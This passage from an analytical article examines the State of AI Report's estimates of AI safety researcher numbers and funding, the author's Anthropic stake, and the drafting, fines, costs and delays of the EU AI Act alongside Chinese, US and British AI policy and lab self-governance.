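The figures of 50 and 100 are both upper limits, so they do not contradict each other. Leaving out the academic groups could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. If both totals were close to their limits, the academic groups would have employed about half of the researchers. In the chart of staff shares, 36% of staff at HCAI, apparently the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, worked on alignment. At that share, a centre would need about 70 staff to have 25 alignment researchers, which is a lot for a university group. More likely, the total was well below 100, or the summary left out people who worked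 on alignment only part of the time.

Anthropic had the highest share of staff working on alignment, at 42%, although DeepMind had the largest team. A small organisation can reach a high share with few researchers. A team of 20 makes up 42% of a company with 48 employees but only 2% of one with 1,000. The percentage is a reasonable guide to a company's priorities, but team size is a better guide to how much research it can do.

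### Where the 300 came from

A year later the number had apparently tripled. Benaich and Hogarth wrote on the staffing slide that an estimated 300 researchers were working full-time on AI safety. In their launch essay, they placed the same 300 "at large AI labs" and compared that figure with "under 100" the year before.

| Source | Number | Work counted | Employers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 summary | Under 50 | AI safety, full-time | Major AI labs |
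| 2021 alignment slide | Under 100 | Long-term alignment | Seven industry and academic organisations |
| 2022 slide | About 300 | AI safety, full-time | No limit stated |
| 2022 launch essay | About 300 | AI safety | Large AI labs |

If the launch essay were right, the major labs would have gone from fewer than 50 safety researchers to 300 in twelve months. Nothing on the slide supports that. Its examples of growth are mostly outside the labs:

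- The Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research were new non-profit organisations.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI had become independent of an Oxford institute, which moved existing staff rather than adding new ones.
- More than 750 people had taken part in an online course on AGI safety, but they were students of the subject, not full-time researchers.
- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had begun to spend half his time on safety. He is the only example from a large lab, and he would not belong in a full-time count.

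Benaich credited the estimate to others in his thread announcing the edition. The most likely sources are two counts of the whole field, which cover non-profits and universities as well as companies. In August 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, with a range of 200 to 1,000. Three quarters of the 400, or about 300, were in technical research. Stephen McAleese, who has published two counts of the field, also estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 other staff in 2022.

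The change from "under 100" to 300 is therefore almost no evidence of growth. The first figure covers seven organisations and comes from the State of AI team's own research, while the second is someone else's estimate for the entire field. The 2021 count left out many small independent groups. In 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* listed three researchers at the Alignment Research Center and between two and five at Aligned AI.

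The error remains in the State of AI Report's reference file for language models, which its publisher updated in July 2026. The file credits Benaich and Hogarth with finding about 300 safety researchers "at large AI labs". A newer web page on their 2022 edition is safer because it describes "a larger research community" without giving a number.

The staffing slide also has a chart of researchers "by venue/field" labelled "30x". This probably means that the wider field had 30 times as many researchers as AI safety, which would be about 9,000 people compared with 300 in safety. Thirty times is about one and a half orders of magnitude, so it only loosely fits the accompanying claim that safety had "orders of magnitude" fewer researchers. The 9,000 figure would also be a low estimate of everyone working on AI, since it is closer to the size of a large conference than a worldwide profession.

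### How fast the field grew

McAleese's two counts allow a better comparison because the same person made both. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, gives his totals as about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, across 119 organisations. These totals imply compound growth of about 40% a year.

| Staff | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
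| Policy, governance and other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Some of this growth probably came from better counting. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary of the field, technical staff were growing by 21% a year and governance staff by 30%. Working back from 2025 at those rates gives about 340 technical researchers in 2022, close to McAleese's original figure. It also gives nearly 230 governance staff, more than twice his original count. He may have missed many of them the first time, or widened the category later.

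If there were 300 technical researchers in 2022 and their number was growing by 26% a year, there were already about 240 in 2021, so the 2021 figure of fewer than 100 left out more than half of them.

A field growing 26% a year doubles in three years. At that rate it would double roughly ten times between 2021 and Cotra's original date of 2052, enough for safety research to become a large profession, but only twice if AGI arrives in 2027. The shorter forecasts therefore do more than any of the headcounts to support the argument that safety research is neglected.

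McAleese counted organisations that describe their work as AI safety, which leaves out many people. *Safety Research & Resources* mentions an 80,000 Hours estimate of several thousand people working on major AI risks once researchers inside the large companies and universities are included. Published papers also suggest a wider field. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* examined the most-cited tenth of safety articles from each year. American authors contributed to 58% of them, Chinese authors to 20% and European authors to 15%. Many of those authors work in ordinary university departments, so a count of specialist organisations would miss them. But a paper on making image recognition more robust can count as safety research while having little to do with catastrophic risk, so a count based on papers would include too many people for the 2022 edition's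 definition.

After these corrections, the claim that the number of people working on AI safety tripled in a year no longer holds. Few people worked on safety either way, since even several thousand would be a small part of the AI workforce.

### Following the money

In 2022, Benaich and Hogarth also compared funding. They concluded that donations and venture capital for safety together were far below venture capital for capabilities. Total safety funding was less than DeepMind's operating costs for 2018.

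The result depends on how they sorted the companies. They counted fundraising by Adept, Hugging Face, Cohere, AI21, Stability and Inflection as capabilities funding, and all of Anthropic's as safety funding. But a year earlier they had introduced Anthropic as a possible "third pole" of AGI research beside OpenAI and DeepMind, and their own staff figures implied that 58% of its employees did not work on alignment. Anthropic was also by far the largest recipient, raising $580 million in April 2022 on top of its first $124 million. As with RLHF, much of its work could reasonably go in either category.

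The report did the opposite with DeepMind, using its operating costs as the measure of capabilities spending even though it had the largest alignment team in the 2021 count. The safety total covered only donations and venture capital, so it missed what DeepMind, OpenAI and Google spent on safety from their own budgets. That omission understated safety funding, while counting all of Anthropic overstated it. Safety would remain far behind under any sensible division, so the general conclusion is still sound, but the size of the gap can't be read from the chart.

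The slide's title began "Funding secured", which soon proved wrong. Benaich and Hogarth named two main funders, Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried through the FTX Foundation. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the foundation's main grant programme closed, and many groups never received the money it had promised. Bankman-Fried had also led Anthropic's $580 million round, so the donations and the venture capital on the chart depended partly on the same person. Anthropic kept that investment, but the non-profits' funding was not protected in the same way.

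The State of AI Report 2022 also forecast that investors and donors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year. Benaich marked this right in 2023 because Anthropic had raised $450 million. The grade holds up even if one counts only the money that went to alignment. At the 2021 staff share of 42%, that would be $189 million, and any share above 22% would be enough. But the forecast was about *dedicated* organisations, and the same report described Conjecture as the first well-funded start-up to work purely on alignment. By that standard Anthropic did not qualify, and "partly right" would have been a fairer grade.

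### Hogarth's stake in Anthropic

The 2022 edition discloses on its last pages that Hogarth had invested his own money in Anthropic as an angel investor. Benaich's disclosure refers readers to his firm's list of investments. Hogarth's stake matters because several of the report's choices favoured Anthropic. The report ranked the company first for its share of alignment staff, using research that readers could not check, and treated all of its fundraising as money for safety.

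There is little sign that the stake distorted the main argument. Counting Anthropic as a safety organisation made the funding gap look smaller, which weakened the authors' case that safety was neglected. In 2022 they also marked as wrong their own forecast that Anthropic would become the third pole of AGI research. Hogarth had left the report by the time Benaich graded the $100 million forecast. The disclosure would have been more useful next to the funding chart than at the end of a deck of more than 100 slides.

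A less visible problem is that the sources were closely connected. Moskovitz funded Open Philanthropy, where Cotra made her forecast, and also invested in Anthropic. Cotra's advisers included Dario Amodei, who led Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center was one of the new organisations the authors praised. Because the predicted date, the largest safety company and much of the money came from one small circle, the sources' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though this doesn't make the forecast wrong.

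Hogarth repeated the staff figures to a much larger audience in April 2023, in a *Financial Times* essay titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He wrote that fewer than 100 researchers worked on alignment across the core AGI labs, and that alignment researchers made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. These were the 2021 figures, by then 18 months old, and the count of fewer than 100 had covered seven organisations, including academic groups as well as labs. The percentages supported his argument better than the total because they showed safety's share of each company's staff. He used them to urge companies to spend more on alignment. Longreads lists this among his main proposals, along with more cooperation and some government oversight.

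### Newer figures

Later editions moved from counting people to comparing budgets. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) reported that outside safety organisations each had less to spend in a year than a leading lab spent in a day. The comparison gives a good idea of how little independent groups can afford. Like the 2022 funding chart, though, it doesn't show labs' own safety research separately, because that is included in their daily spending.

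Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with the use of AI, even though more organisations have adopted policies on it and more countries have set up safety institutes. Responsible AI is a much broader field than the one Benaich and Hogarth tried to count, because it includes privacy and other legal questions.

Headcounts may soon become a poorer measure of safety research. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index in which the company's model, Claude, led 26% of measured model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work. The index covers model development in general, with no separate figure for safety. If AI systems take on a similar share of safety research, the amount done will depend less on the number of researchers,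 and the balance between safety and capabilities will depend more on how companies divide their computing power.

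## The draft EU AI Act and other attempts to govern AI

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. It could become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a text. Benaich and Hogarth explained the draft in three slides of the 2021 edition and called the EU the first "(and heavy handed) mover" in AI regulation. On their web page for that edition, they now advise readers to treat this material as a record of the proposal, not as a guide to today's legal duties.

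### What the draft required

The draft regulated AI systems according to how people use them. Benaich and Hogarth described three groups:

- Prohibited systems included those that distort people's behaviour with "subliminal techniques", target vulnerable groups, give people social scores or identify them remotely in real time by their faces or other physical traits.
- High-risk systems were safety components of larger systems, and systems that could affect people's fundamental rights.
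- Low-risk systems were all the rest.

A high-risk system would have to work as its user intended, produce outputs people could interpret, and be secure, robust and as accurate as advertised. Its maker would have to write technical documentation, keep logs of its behaviour, manage its risks and make sure people could oversee it. Foreign companies would also have to comply if their systems reached the EU.

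This summary is fair, but it makes the draft look broader than it was. Benaich and Hogarth wrote that all AI systems had to meet some minimal requirements, mainly to inform users. The draft placed those duties only on certain systems, such as chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes, and none on systems like spam filters. Its ban on real-time identification covered only police use in public places, with exceptions. Benaich and Hogarth also gave examples of high-risk uses, such as infrastructure and transport, but left out some of the most familiar ones. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online summary of the law, lists exam marking, CV sorting and credit scoring.

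The 2021 edition gave the draft's maximum fine as €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. The higher of the two applied, so the percentage set the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €1 billion, for example, could be fined up to €60 million. The draft reserved this top rate for prohibited practices and for poor data governance in high-risk systems, and set lower limits for other breaches. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the final law raised the top rate to €35 million or 7%. The law also cut the limits for other breaches.

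| Breach by a company with €1 billion in turnover | Maximum fine in the draft | Maximum fine in the final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practice | €60 million (6%) | €70 million (7%) |
| Poor data governance in a high-risk system | €60 million (6%) | €30 million (3%) |
| Most other high-risk duties | €40 million (4%) | €30 million (3%) |
| False information to authorities | €20 million (2%) | €10 million (1%) |

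### What it would cost

Benaich and Hogarth wrote that the Commission put annual compliance costs at 17% of the value of a reference AI system. The figure comes from the study behind the Commission's impact assessment, which assumed a system worth €170,000 and estimated the yearly cost at about €29,300. 송 (2026) still quoted that sum in October 2026, in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*.

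The 17% is closer to an upper limit than a typical cost, because it assumes the company was not already doing any of the required work. The proposal itself gave lower estimates for a high-risk system of the same value: €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% together. Later estimates still vary. Mills gives a Commission range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, or 14% to 24% of €170,000.

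The slide's other estimate was that the whole industry would pay between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025 if the rules covered 10% of systems. A 17% cost on a tenth of systems is 1.7% of all AI spending, so the range implies a market of €94 billion to €194 billion. The two estimates are consistent, but the total depends on a market forecast made before ChatGPT. Nobody can check the total against actual costs, because the high-risk rules did not apply in 2025.

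### The objections and the Commission's case

Benaich and Hogarth considered the Act a step in the right direction but reported several objections. Researchers had not worked out how to measure fairness, interpretability and robustness, so any evaluation of high-risk systems would be flawed. It was unclear whether governments could enforce the law or all companies could comply. The risk categories might be too coarse, and the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, wanted lighter rules for systems that businesses sell to other businesses.

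The Commission argues that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Someone who loses a job or a public benefit because of such a decision may struggle to show that it was unfair, and existing laws do not fully deal with this. Since most AI systems pose little or no risk, the Commission wanted to impose heavy duties only on uses that could do serious harm.

The difficulty of understanding AI systems supports both the Commission's case and the technical objection. The objection is strong against a duty to prove that a system is fair, but weaker against duties to keep logs, write documentation and appoint a human overseer, because an inspector can check these without solving a research problem. The think tank's proposal has a more basic flaw, which is that companies sell CV-sorting software to other businesses, but the people it may harm are job applicants.

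Benaich and Hogarth also noted that individuals could not bring complaints under the draft, although they could under the EU's data protection law. Negotiators changed this in the final Act, which lets anyone complain to a national authority.

### A law that arrived late

The timetable in the 2022 edition, which Benaich and Hogarth credited to the lawyer Dessislava Fessenko, was too optimistic at every stage.

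| Step | Expected in October 2022 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final vote | 2023 | Parliament in March 2024, Council in May 2024 |
| Law takes effect | Second half of 2023 | In force on 1 August 2024, with the first rules applying on 2 February 2025 |
| Technical standards | By 31 October 2024 | First standard in October 2026 |

The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, so the forecast of the vote was wrong by only a few months. Before then, Benaich had criticised governments in the 2023 edition for a "lack of concrete progress" on AI regulation, according to Perrigo's *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (2023).

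The forecast for standards was much less accurate. A harmonised standard turns a general duty, such as "be robust", into specific procedures, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, traces the delay. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

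The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In the preamble, lawmakers blame late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

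The 2021 objection about enforcement has therefore held up well. The postponement is weaker evidence for the technical objection, because committees can be slow even when the science is clear.

The 2022 edition also expressed optimism about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Spain launched the first in June 2022. But the 2026 law gave national authorities until August 2027 to set theirs up, according to the Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

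As of December 2026, much of the Act applies. Eight bans have been in force since February 2025, and a ninth, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The amending law also gave the Commission's AI Office detailed enforcement powers over some systems, including daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €1 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €137,000 a day.

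Legal scholars disagree with lawmakers about whether the delay solves anything. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also weakens protection, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems used by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

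In 2024, Benaich's team predicted that the EU would worry it had gone too far with the Act and soften its early implementation. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records this prediction as partly right, based on evidence from 2025. The postponement came after the twelve months the prediction covered, but it fits the prediction better than anything that happened during that period.

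### The missing language models

Neither edition's slides on the Act discuss general-purpose models, the category that includes the large language models whose growth both editions covered closely. In 2021 there was little to discuss, because the draft regulated particular uses of AI, and the same language model can be used for many things, such as writing a poem or ranking job applicants.

The 2022 omission is harder to excuse because the Council was already discussing general-purpose AI. In November 2021, a month after the first edition, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed an article on these systems. The article would have exempted developers from the high-risk duties unless they intended their systems for a high-risk use. In May 2022 France proposed applying some of those duties to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted a version of this proposal in December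 2022, and Parliament added its own rules in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

The final law's separate chapter on these models has applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, summarise the training data publicly and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it for serious dangers and reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times what DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The rules cover companies outside the EU that offer their models there, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

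By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### China, the United States and Britain

The EU proposed the first general AI law, but China had binding rules on one kind of AI sooner. The 2021 edition described a Chinese draft on recommendation algorithms, which choose the products, posts and videos that people see. Like the EU's draft, it required companies to tell people when they were dealing with such a system and forbade hidden manipulation. It also banned "unreasonable" price differences based on customer profiles, which the EU's draft did not address. China's rules took effect in March 2022, nearly three years before the EU's first bans.

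Benaich and Hogarth thought some of the Chinese rules were meant to weaken the country's big technology companies, and reported fears that the state would gain access to private data and code. They were sceptical of China's separate ethical norms for AI, which promised fairness and privacy while the government used AI for censorship and surveillance. They proposed one test, which was how China would treat patent applications for facial recognition aimed at Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

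The United States had no general federal law on AI or consumer privacy. Congress had ignored the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, and only California, Colorado and Virginia had comprehensive privacy laws. Virginia's law was much weaker than California's because people had to opt out of data sharing one website at a time and could not sue. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order to counter state AI laws through lawsuits and pressure over funding.

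By 2022 the US government was doing more to restrict computer chips than AI systems. It had ordered Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their most advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Benaich and Hogarth supported the military argument for this order by citing a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips in 24 Chinese military contracts. This is good evidence that the Chinese military bought American chips, but 24 public contracts can't show how much it depended on them.

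Congress had also passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. Companies that accepted its subsidies could not expand chip production in China for ten years. The slide's text correctly gives the sum for semiconductors as $53 billion, plus a tax credit. Its title gives $250 billion, but most of that was for general science.

Benaich and Hogarth warned that losing access to the best chips could stall much of Chinese industry, but they also expected China to speed up its own development. The second prediction looks more accurate, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a leading ranking of web-development models in July 2026. This one ranking does not show that China leads overall, and Chinese developers might have done even better with unrestricted access to chips.

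The British government was the only one that the 2022 edition praised for taking catastrophic risk seriously. In its 2021 national AI strategy, the government said it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned AGI" seriously and promised to monitor the technology and work with national security experts to prevent catastrophes. Benaich and Hogarth titled the slide "The UK is taking the lead", which was accurate about the government's language, but the passages they quoted put no duties on AI companies.

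### How the labs tried to govern themselves

The 2021 edition also looked at how AI organisations governed themselves while few laws were in place. DeepMind's founders had reportedly argued that no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. They negotiated with Google for a legal structure like a non-profit's, but Google reportedly refused. Responsibility for ethical oversight passed from an independent DeepMind board to a committee inside Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which left DeepMind even less separate from the rest of the company.

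Anthropic's founders registered it from the start as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. They also planned to give a committee with no ties to Anthropic or its investors the final say on who sat on the board. The committee would be a stronger safeguard than the corporate form alone, because directors who neglected the public purpose could lose their seats. It would still depend on outsiders being willing to overrule managers who know the company's finances and technology better than they do.

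In 2019 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major AI company would substantially change how it governed itself. They marked the prediction wrong a year later, but in 2022 they changed the grade to right, citing Anthropic's governance structure. That was generous, since Anthropic did not exist in 2019 and had set up a new structure rather than changing an old one. The State of AI Report's predictions page still counts the prediction as a miss.

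Benaich and Hogarth's better-known forecast was that Anthropic would become a "third pole" of AGI research by publishing work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, within a year. They graded it wrong in October 2022 with the words "Not yet". Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public five months later, and by December 2026 it was one of the three companies with the strongest publicly available models, along with OpenAI and Google.

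The volunteer group EleutherAI, by contrast, wanted anyone to be able to download and study large models. Its members argued that companies have "explicit incentives to downplay risks" and that outside safety researchers need direct access to models. The group began on a Discord server in July 2020 and within about a year had released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and models with up to 6 billion parameters. People downloaded the models more than 500,000 times in August 2021 alone.

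The argument about access is well supported. For example, researchers who remove attention heads to see what they do need a model whose weights they can alter. But a developer cannot recall a model after release, and people can train away its safeguards. The case for openness was therefore easier to make for EleutherAI's small models than for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Volunteer groups also had trouble keeping their staff. By October 2022, core members of EleutherAI had left for OpenAI, Conjecture and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

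BigScience was a more organised form of open research. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led this one-year workshop, which had 600 researchers from 50 countries by September 2021. It used a French government supercomputer and had working groups on subjects such as bias and the carbon cost of training. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a multilingual model about the size of GPT-3, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. The licence gives the developers legal grounds to object to misuse but does not physically prevent it.

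### Regulating AI labs like biosafety labs

In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth forecast that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU would back a proposal to regulate AGI labs like biosafety labs. Biosafety labs have four levels of containment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. A similar system for AI would let companies build more powerful models only if they adopted stronger safeguards.

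A year later Benaich graded the forecast wrong because calls for regulation had grown but no politician had backed this approach. The grade was defensible but strict, since in September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence, which is close to the idea but lacks the comparison with biology. Anthropic made that comparison the same month in a safety policy with levels modelled on biosafety levels, but this was a company's voluntary policy, so it did not count towards the forecast.

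In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than the forecast by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike biosafety rules, which allow dangerous research under containment, the bill would forbid it. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and its passage would not strictly have fulfilled the forecast.

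In June 2023 the British government chose Hogarth to lead what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that studied the risks of the most advanced models. In October, Air Street Press (2023) announced that he had stepped back from the State of AI Report to concentrate on this work. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had assisted with the 2022 edition, also joined the government as an adviser on AI. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which could test companies' models with their cooperation but had no power to license the labs.
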